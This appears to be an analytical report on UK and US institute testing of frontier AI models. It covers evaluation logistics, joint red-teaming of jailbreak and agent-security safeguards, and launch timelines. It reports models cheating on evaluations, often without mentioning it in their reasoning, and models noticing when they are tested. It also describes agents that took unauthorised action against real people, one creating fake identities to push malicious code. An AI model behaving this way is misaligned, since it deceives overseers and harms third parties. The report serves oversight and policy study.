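Another problem is that models cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test instead of the intended target. Every model in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* cheated some of the time without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

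A correct answer therefore no longer proves that a model has the ability being tested, so testers have to check how the model reached it. Asking the model isn't reliable, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. UK AISI uses another AI model to look for suspicious behaviour and reviews the records by hand before it publishes results on capabilities. The institute says this work delays reliable results but doesn't say by how much.

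Sometimes a result is still unreliable after checking. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a range of 13 to 11,400) if METR excluded the runs with cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust, and instead relied on OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

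Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026), a private testing organisation, warned that a model may then behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. This mainly affects tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives people, because a good answer might only show that the model noticed the test. The obvious remedy is more realistic tests, but these take time to build, and models may learn to recognise them too.

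Testers also have to set up their systems more carefully. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models on a hacking task with internet access and without the companies' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that created fake identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

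The institute stopped all related tests within an hour of the alarm, which would have been inconvenient for a company waiting to launch. It has since been adding tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It can do much of this work before the next model arrives, but people will still have to respond when the monitoring detects a problem.

### Ways to save time

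Most tests repeat each task many times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model passes half the time, 100 runs are enough to estimate its success rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 runs to within about 5. If it passes 98% of the time, 100 runs are enough to get within about 3 points. Running every task the same number of times therefore wastes effort on tasks with predictable results.

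UK AISI built a tool called optstop to avoid unnecessary test runs. It recalculates the uncertainty as results come in, and stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or further runs have stopped changing the uncertainty. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that in trials on public tests of mathematics, science and writing, optstop cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores.

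The savings will probably be smaller for the longest tests. A test with only 12 runs has few to cut, and if they all run at the same time, stopping one may save computing without making the report ready sooner. Stopping early could also miss rare successes, and a model that breaks into a network once in 200 attempts is still dangerous. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop requires more data before stopping.

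UK AISI is also looking for the smallest token limit at which a model's results stop improving, and for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Companies can reduce the administrative work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of access, which would leave less to negotiate each time, and a single person at the company to coordinate the test.

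Access during development could save more time than any of these, because it lets the slow work begin before the model is finished. OpenAI and Anthropic already have ongoing work with the institutes. In 2024 UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the final one for the results to carry over. The institute said that how similar a proxy must be is an open scientific question. More training could add a dangerous ability after the testers have finished.

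*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company wait at least ten days before using a new version of a model internally. The wait would start when the company registered that exact version with an auditor. This would prevent a company from testing one version and using another, but every substantial update would start a new wait. For a public launch, a sensible compromise might be to run the slow tests on an early version, then repeat the light ones on the final model to check for important changes.

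### What a shorter test gives up

A short test is more likely to miss something. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, another of UK AISI's simulated networks, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose its true success rate is 30%. The chance of seeing no success at all in *n* attempts is then 0.7 to the power *n*:

| Attempts | Chance of missing the ability |
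|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |

Testers with time for only two attempts would have had about an even chance of concluding that the model couldn't do it. Running more attempts doesn't make up for cutting each one short. UK AISI reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a hundred attempts limited to 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed.

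Short tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example if nobody has time to notice that it cheated. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer access reduces both kinds of error, because evaluators can tailor tests to the model, correct mistakes and retest. They acknowledge that longer access takes more company staff time and can interfere with release schedules.

Short tests are reasonably good for finding flaws to fix, but poor for showing that a model is safe. If a tester gets past a filter in an afternoon, the company knows that the filter has a hole, but an afternoon of failed attempts is little evidence that it has none. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

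The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most tests of serious risks, as miclchen noted. If a company gave testers access a week before its planned launch and waited for a test of that length, it would launch three weeks late even if the testers found nothing to fix.

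## What joint testing has found and fixed

The fullest public accounts of the institutes helping companies find and fix flaws are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It carries out tasks on a computer for a user and can use websites where the user is logged in. An attacker who took control of it could act in the user's name, so a security hole in an agent is usually more dangerous than one in a chatbot that only answers questions.

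CAISI had tested OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities for more than a year, but looking for security flaws in this kind of product was new. OpenAI gave the team early access to the agent, which helped them learn how its parts fitted together, and they attacked it after its release. They found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on other websites.

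At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. But its team included experts in both ordinary cybersecurity and the security of AI agents, who combined the two fields to build an attack that worked about half the time. They used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

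CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI's own engineers initially thought the flaws were harmless. If so, the case would be stronger evidence for outside testing, because the company would have dismissed a real danger. But CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's account, and OpenAI attributes the mistake to CAISI.

CAISI found the flaws after the release, so finding them can't have delayed it. Users were exposed until the flaws were fixed, but probably for a few weeks at most, because OpenAI dates the collaboration to July. If CAISI had found the flaws during its early access, fixing them would have delayed the release by about a day at most. Finding them might have added more time, but OpenAI doesn't say how long that took.

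### Four months on biological safeguards

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for much longer. In May 2025 it began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm. It was looking for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to help with something it should refuse, and a universal one works on many different requests without being redesigned for each.

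The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack the new version.

OpenAI gave the testers a lot of help that a criminal wouldn't have:

- unreleased versions of the safeguards, and "helpful-only" models with some of the safeguards removed
- its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse
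- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- test versions with some protections switched off, so that the testers could study the others separately

It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Without that, they would have spent much of their time getting back in.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of its classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. Testing the complete product was especially useful because some weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured it. Harmful material could get in or out without any filter checking it, which a test of the filter alone would have missed.

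According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger over these months. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Stopping attackers before they are ready seems a sensible standard for a safeguard, since nobody knows how to build an unbreakable one.

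### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic uses a system called Constitutional Classifiers to detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of it, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out, and Anthropic kept giving them access as it improved the system. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, but Anthropic doesn't say which ones they found before release.

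Most of the weaknesses let users disguise a harmful request so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic patched some of these and used others to improve detection more generally. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard to deal with the underlying type of weakness.

This redesign may be the most valuable result in either company's account, because a patch often stops only one version of an attack. A redesign is also the repair most likely to delay a launch if testers find the problem late. Anthropic doesn't say how long this one took or whether it delayed a model's release.

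In September 2025 Anthropic was still using one of the testers' findings to strengthen its defences. The testers had built an automated system that gradually turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak. Attack methods also keep improving. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The institutes had at least as much access at Anthropic as at OpenAI. They received models with full safeguards, with none, and with levels in between, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also had the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the classifiers' score for each attempt, which helped them refine their attacks. The teams were in touch every day at critical times. The institutes also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about threats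 and pointed out where it might need more evidence.

The access both companies gave is much better evidence that developers will be open with a tester who can't block a launch than their praise in 2024 was.

### Testing between launches

OpenAI didn't tie UK AISI's biological work to any one launch, and wrote that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Anthropic also found that single evaluations were useful but longer collaborations uncovered more complex weaknesses.

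Testers who already know a system don't spend the first days of each test learning how it works. They can also check a month later whether a fix still works. The same safeguards often protect more than one model, so a weakness found before one launch can also be fixed for the next.

Continuous work is also less likely to delay a release. UK AISI started testing at least a month before ChatGPT Agent came out and at least two months before GPT-5, but had only a few working days with some later models. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testing changed either launch date. But a company that gets a report in June about a product due in August has a good chance of fixing the problem without changing the date.

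Continuous testing can't replace a final check, however, partly because some safeguards don't carry over unchanged from one model to the next. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read patterns inside the model while it writes an answer. Those patterns differ from model to model, so the company has to train and adjust the classifiers separately for each, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.)

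Another objection is that testing without a deadline is convenient for the company, because if the next round is always a few weeks away, nobody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough today. A launch forces that decision, so it is a good time for the company to publish what the testers have broken and what it hasn't yet fixed.

Continuous testing also spreads the engineers' work on meetings and special test versions across the year, so less of it falls in the busy weeks before a launch. But it might well increase the total amount of work.

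### OpenAI's accounts from 2026

OpenAI's 2026 system cards give shorter and less flattering accounts of joint testing than the September 2025 posts did.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards, which are meant to prevent its use for hacking. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it sent back prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked before the model was released. CAISI tested the same model for cyber and biological capabilities.

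UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attacking and repairing the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released generally on 9 July. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

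Critics who say that voluntary testing can't constrain companies could reasonably cite this case, because the institute kept breaking the safeguards and the company launched anyway. But OpenAI never relied on any one safeguard being unbreakable. It argued that an attacker must complete a long chain of steps to cause severe harm, that other protections could interrupt the chain, and that the new safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. The testers could also see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. A criminal without that help would need longer, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

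The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, describes jailbreak testing by four private organisations but no similar round with UK AISI. UK AISI did study how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it had limited time and couldn't finish the part where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI also retested Astra with previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and none produced a successful attack that met its criteria. Keeping old attacks and trying them on each new model gets more value from past testing with little extra work.

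The main cases differ in when the testers found the flaws and in how well the company could show that it had fixed them:

| Case | Testers | When they found the flaws | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent security | CAISI | After release | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AISI | May to August 2025, across two launches | Many improvements, with repeated retesting |
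| Anthropic's classifiers | Both | Before and after release | Patches and one redesign, with some work unfinished |
| GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards | UK AISI | Before release | Updated, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards | UK AISI | Before general release | OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected similar ones |

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

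The other large developers have announced plans for joint work, but the announcements don't describe flaws or fixes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind broadened its partnership with UK AISI from testing to wider research, and promised to share models, data and ideas and to publish joint reports (Google DeepMind, 2025). The topics include monitoring a model's reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on employment, according to Fortune (2025).

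Microsoft signed agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI in May 2026. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that "one-off testing" isn't enough. It planned to work with CAISI on shared methods and datasets for finding how models fail or how people misuse them. It also planned to study with UK AISI how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* also explains this work. Microsoft promised to share what it learns.

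xAI's agreement with CAISI covers testing both before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

The post titles on UK AISI's blog up to late October 2026 include the new partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none is about flaws fixed with those companies or with xAI. This is weak evidence about what the testers have found, because companies may report repairs in their own documents or keep them private. But it means the case for joint testing depends heavily on two companies that cooperated unusually early. Results might be worse at a company that joined reluctantly, or better at one whose safeguards nobody had attacked so thoroughly before.

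### How far to trust the participants

The companies that made the repairs wrote both of the September 2025 accounts and chose what to include. The institutes endorsed these accounts but added little. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Britain's AISI said that the in-depth access the companies gave it had helped its evaluations, and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST did much the same two weeks later.

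Everyone involved had reasons to present the work as a success, since the companies could show customers that they take security seriously and the institutes could show their governments that they are useful. The companies did admit to some embarrassing weaknesses, such as an attack on a popular product that worked half the time, but mostly after fixing them. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help criminals, so the delay is reasonable, but it also means that readers hear much less about any repairs that failed than about those that worked.

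Fortune also raised the concern that a research partnership with Google DeepMind could make it harder for UK AISI to stay objective when it tests the company's models. UK AISI depends on the companies' goodwill even without such a partnership. So far, it has still published bad news about a company it works with closely. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

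The harm these repairs prevented is much harder to estimate. A repair prevented an attack only if, without the joint testing, someone would have found the flaw before the company fixed it, wanted to exploit it, and got past the remaining protections. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to find without the same access and expertise. The more than a dozen vulnerability reports could therefore have prevented several serious attacks or none.

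Private testers might have found the same flaws. OpenAI already used such testers widely, and GPT-5's biological safeguards had gone through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns by the time it was released. The best evidence comes from GPT-5.6. Four private organisations tested its safeguards for more than a month, with much the same access to the monitor's reasoning as UK AISI had, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still broke the cyber safeguards in every round.

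This suggests that UK AISI found flaws the others had missed, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the institute's findings were new, or whether they came before or after OpenAI had fixed what the private teams reported. With GPT-6 Astra, the four private teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that helped with developing attacks, though the company doesn't say whether those would have met the same criteria. Even so, a clean result from several good teams doesn't mean there is nothing left to find.

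Companies could help settle the question by publishing how much the testers' findings overlap. Suppose an institute finds 12 flaws and a private team working separately finds 10, including 4 that both found. The institute has found 8 flaws that the private team missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total, 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30, which leaves about 12 flaws that neither team has found. If the institute had also found all 10 of the private team's flaws, it would have added only 2, and the estimate would be that no flaws remain.

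The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimated total too low. But a company could publish these counts without telling attackers anything about how the flaws work.

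## Release dates under voluntary testing, from 2023 to May 2026

Between the Bletchley summit and May 2026, the British and American institutes tested about a dozen named frontier models before release. There is no known report of a test postponing any of those launches. But the record has large gaps, because hardly anyone has published when testers got access. UK AISI got access to at least two important models, Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only after the public did.

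### What the companies promised

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each agreed to let a government team test his company's latest models before release. Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", and his officials then had to work out what that meant.

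The government testers first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then have asked for the same. They agreed instead on testing over a connection to the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers would ask a model about a harmless virus to find out whether it could help with a dangerous one that needs the same skills.

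The deal apparently didn't specify how long before a launch testers should get a model. The UK government's statement on testing from Bletchley that November didn't either, and no company promised in it to hand over every model.

In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model on the market, without giving UK AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

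Whether a company had broken a promise depends on what it had committed to. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists four companies that committed to pre-release access, and Meta isn't one of them. Meta had joined the Bletchley statement, but that statement is too vague to break in this way.

Ian Hogarth was more positive in May, writing in the UK AI Security Institute's progress report that the leading companies had shown "real engagement" with pre-release testing. But he mentioned only one frontier model that the institute had tested before launch. It was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which three people with knowledge of the matter later named to TIME. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

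The difficulties Clark described didn't last long. Within about two months of the Politico report, and without any new law, Anthropic gave UK AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release on 20 June 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that this access was very shallow, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything better.

### Six models tested before release

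The table lists the best-documented cases. "Not published" means neither the company nor the institutes gave a date in their main accounts of the test.

| Model | Testers' access | Release | Institutes published results | Signs that testing affected the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dates not published | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | None. Anthropic had the initial findings before release |
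| OpenAI o1 | Dates not published | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | None. OpenAI had the initial findings before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI from 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 26 November 2025 | None. Anthropic called it fairly short notice |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI for eight days in November 2025 | November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Dates not published | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | April 2026 | None. Anthropic chose to restrict the release |
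| GPT-5.5 | Dates not published | April 2026 | Between 28 April and 5 May 2026 | None. OpenAI launched before UK AISI could check the final safeguards |

The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly. In their technical report, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) describe "a limited period of access" without giving its length. One passage of the report gives the release date as 10 October, but the introduction and the date in the model's version number both point to 22 October.

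Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though government testers had been able to get past its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the American testers succeeded in most cases, using jailbreaks that anyone could find online. UK AISI also found that it could routinely get around the safeguards.

The testers hadn't advised the company to wait, so the release did not go against their advice. The report warns readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was fit for release. NIST noted that the weakness was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, so holding back this one model would have done little to stop people getting harmful answers from a chatbot. A delay would have made more sense if the model had been much more dangerous than its rivals, but in most of the published tests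 it was roughly level with them.

The testers used an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), it also made mistakes in using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to handle these mistakes, ran all the tests, found that some problems remained, and then ran all the tests again.

Early access of this kind lets the company finish the product while the testers work. But the testers had to spend part of a short window working around faults that OpenAI might have fixed a little later. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests, so the results could understate the capabilities of the model about to be released.

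NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model tested. It also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. Otherwise, it mostly performed about as well as models already on sale, so the results gave OpenAI little reason to postpone the launch.

In both 2024 cases, the company announced at launch that the institutes had tested the model. Anthropic did so in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI in its *o1 System Card* (2024). The institutes published their findings four weeks after the Claude release and 13 days after o1's. Publishing the findings after release spares the company a wait, but customers have to decide whether to use the model before they can read them.

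Dates are better documented for 2025, but testers had worse access. UK AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only a week before launch. It covered the model in a post on misalignment on 26 November, more than eight weeks after the model's release. The same post drew on tests of a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. With so little time before launch, testers who needed another week would have had to ask Anthropic to delay the release, and there is no sign that they asked.

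### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was the only company to come out well in the Politico report, but it faced criticism in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, the document in which it normally describes safety tests. It published a short card 22 days later. On 28 April it added details of specific tests and mentioned outside testers, but didn't name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the protest and later counted 63 signatories. Its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) criticises Google for publishing safety information late and with little detail, and for refusing to tell journalists whether UK AISI had taken part in the testing.

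Google denied breaking its commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". TIME reported, citing Google, that the company shared the model with UK AISI only after the release, though many readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that UK AISI had tested it before the public could use it. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

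Google also defended the March release by calling it "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had said in April that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card once the model was ready for full production. She said Google had already run its own safety tests. But days earlier, Google had made the model available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. The parliamentarians were right that a model anyone can use has been released, even if the company calls it experimental.

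They had a weaker case on government testing itself. As quoted in their letter, the commitments call for outside evaluators "as appropriate" and for companies to disclose how governments are involved, "if at all". A company could comply with that wording without giving UK AISI a model, as long as it disclosed that it hadn't.

The case also suggests that counting delays among pre-release tests will tend to miss the launches that testing was most likely to delay. A company that expects a test to hold up its launch can launch first and give access afterwards, in which case the launch doesn't count as a pre-release test and no delay occurs. This may not have been Google's reason, but any company under a voluntary scheme could do the same. Companies can also withdraw access they used to give. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI first, according to ITPro's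 *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos Preview is the only clear case in this period of a company withholding a finished frontier model from the public for safety reasons, and Anthropic made that decision itself.

Anthropic explained the decision in the model's system card. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it therefore spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before letting its staff use it widely. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. Anthropic then found in its own tests that the model could discover and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company announced the model and gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber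 defence.

Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, didn't require it to restrict the model. It judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and it expected the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It restricted the model because the same skills that help defenders find security holes could have helped criminals hack.

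Government bodies were among the outside testers, and Anthropic considered their results in its overall risk assessment. The results may have made Anthropic more confident in the decision, but according to the system card, the company based the decision on its own findings. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* doesn't give the date the institute's access began, so outsiders can't tell whether its results arrived in time to affect the decision.

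The restriction doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's research much, if at all. Its staff had been using the model for six weeks before the announcement. The restriction mostly hurt customers who would have liked to use the model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated cyber-attacks from start to finish. In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models substantially beat that trend, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that some people consider GPT-5.5 to be on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe.

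The same institute tested two models with similar scores within a few weeks of each other, but one company released its model to a few partners while the other released its model to everyone. The companies' own judgement is the most likely explanation for the difference, but this isn't certain. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they attack real software, and the two companies may have trusted their safeguards to different degrees.

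GPT-5.5 is also the best evidence from this period that a launch date can take priority over a test. OpenAI launched it before UK AISI could check the repaired cyber safeguards. The institute had broken the earlier ones in six hours, so a retest might have delayed the launch by only a few days.

### Why there are no reported delays

One explanation for launches staying on schedule is that the testing was efficient, because testers prepared in advance and reported in time for companies to fix what they could before launch. The other is that the testers had no power over the date, so they ran the tests they had time for and the company launched on schedule regardless of the results.

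The o1 test fits the first explanation fairly well, and the GPT-5.5 test fits the second. UK AISI's dependence on goodwill also supports the second. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs", and that this is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Testers who want to preserve those relationships might not ask for another week even when they need one.

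Both explanations could be true of different launches, and many launches may not show which one applies. If a model is no more dangerous than its rivals, it would launch on time whether or not the institute had the power to delay it. That power would matter only if testers found something serious shortly before a launch, and the public record contains few such cases.

A dozen launches is also a small sample. If institutes' tests delayed one launch in ten, the chance of seeing no delays in 12 launches would be 0.9 to the power 12, or 28%. If they delayed one in four, the chance would be 3%. The record is therefore decent evidence against frequent delays but not against occasional ones. At the one-in-ten rate, it would take 29 launches for the chance of seeing no delays to fall below 5%. These calculations also assume that the public would hear about every delay, which is unlikely for short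 ones.

A few facts about each launch would do much more to separate the two explanations:

- the launch date the company planned before it gave testers access
- the dates when the testers got the model and delivered their findings
- how serious the findings were
- what the company changed because of them, and what it left unfixed at launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 20 May and gives an institute access on 1 May. The institute reports two serious flaws on 12 May. If the company fixes both by 17 May and launches on schedule, the testing was efficient. If it fixes neither and still launches on 20 May, the testing had no effect on what was released or when. Outsiders see the same release date in both cases and can't tell which happened without a list of the changes.

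The parliamentarians' letter asked Google who tests each model and exactly when, but it didn't ask for planned launch dates or lists of changes. According to TIME, UK AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether companies have acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons. Those are good reasons to keep the details of an attack private, but they hardly apply to dates. A company could give the institute its planned launch date in confidence at the start of a test, and the institute could publish it a few months after the release, when it would be little use to competitors.

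## When the US government held models back in 2026

No institute's test is known to have delayed a launch before June 2026. That month, other parts of the US government restricted three finished models. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the controls kept Fable offline for 19 days. White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the public got it 13 days after a small group of companies did. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that promised a voluntary process for such models, but officials hadn't designed it yet, so they dealt with each company separately.

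### Executive Order 14409

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. White House officials then argued for weeks about how strict the government should be and how early it should see new models. A draft from May would have given the government access up to 90 days before public release, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the May plan as mandatory testing, but a source briefed on one draft told The Portland Medium that the scheme was voluntary.

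Ninety days can be longer than the gap between an AI company's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and was ready to launch GPT-5.6 by 26 June. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that Trump put off signing the May version of the order because he worried that it would get "in the way" of leading China. The version he signed allows up to 30 days.

Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on how well a model does on classified cyber tests, so a company can't look up the threshold, but it can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days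 before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company gives the government the full 30 days and then runs a two-week preview for its partners, the public launch comes 44 days after the company handed over the model. The actual delay may be shorter, because the company might have wanted some of that time for its own preparations.

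Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't cite that section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws, which they did ten days later.

The order requires the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, but Axios noted that it doesn't mention CAISI. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, said CAISI's absence was "hard to ignore." CAISI had also been told to take down its announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order.

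The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that under the voluntary design, major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The government intervened in another way before any of these problems had time to appear.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own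 staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

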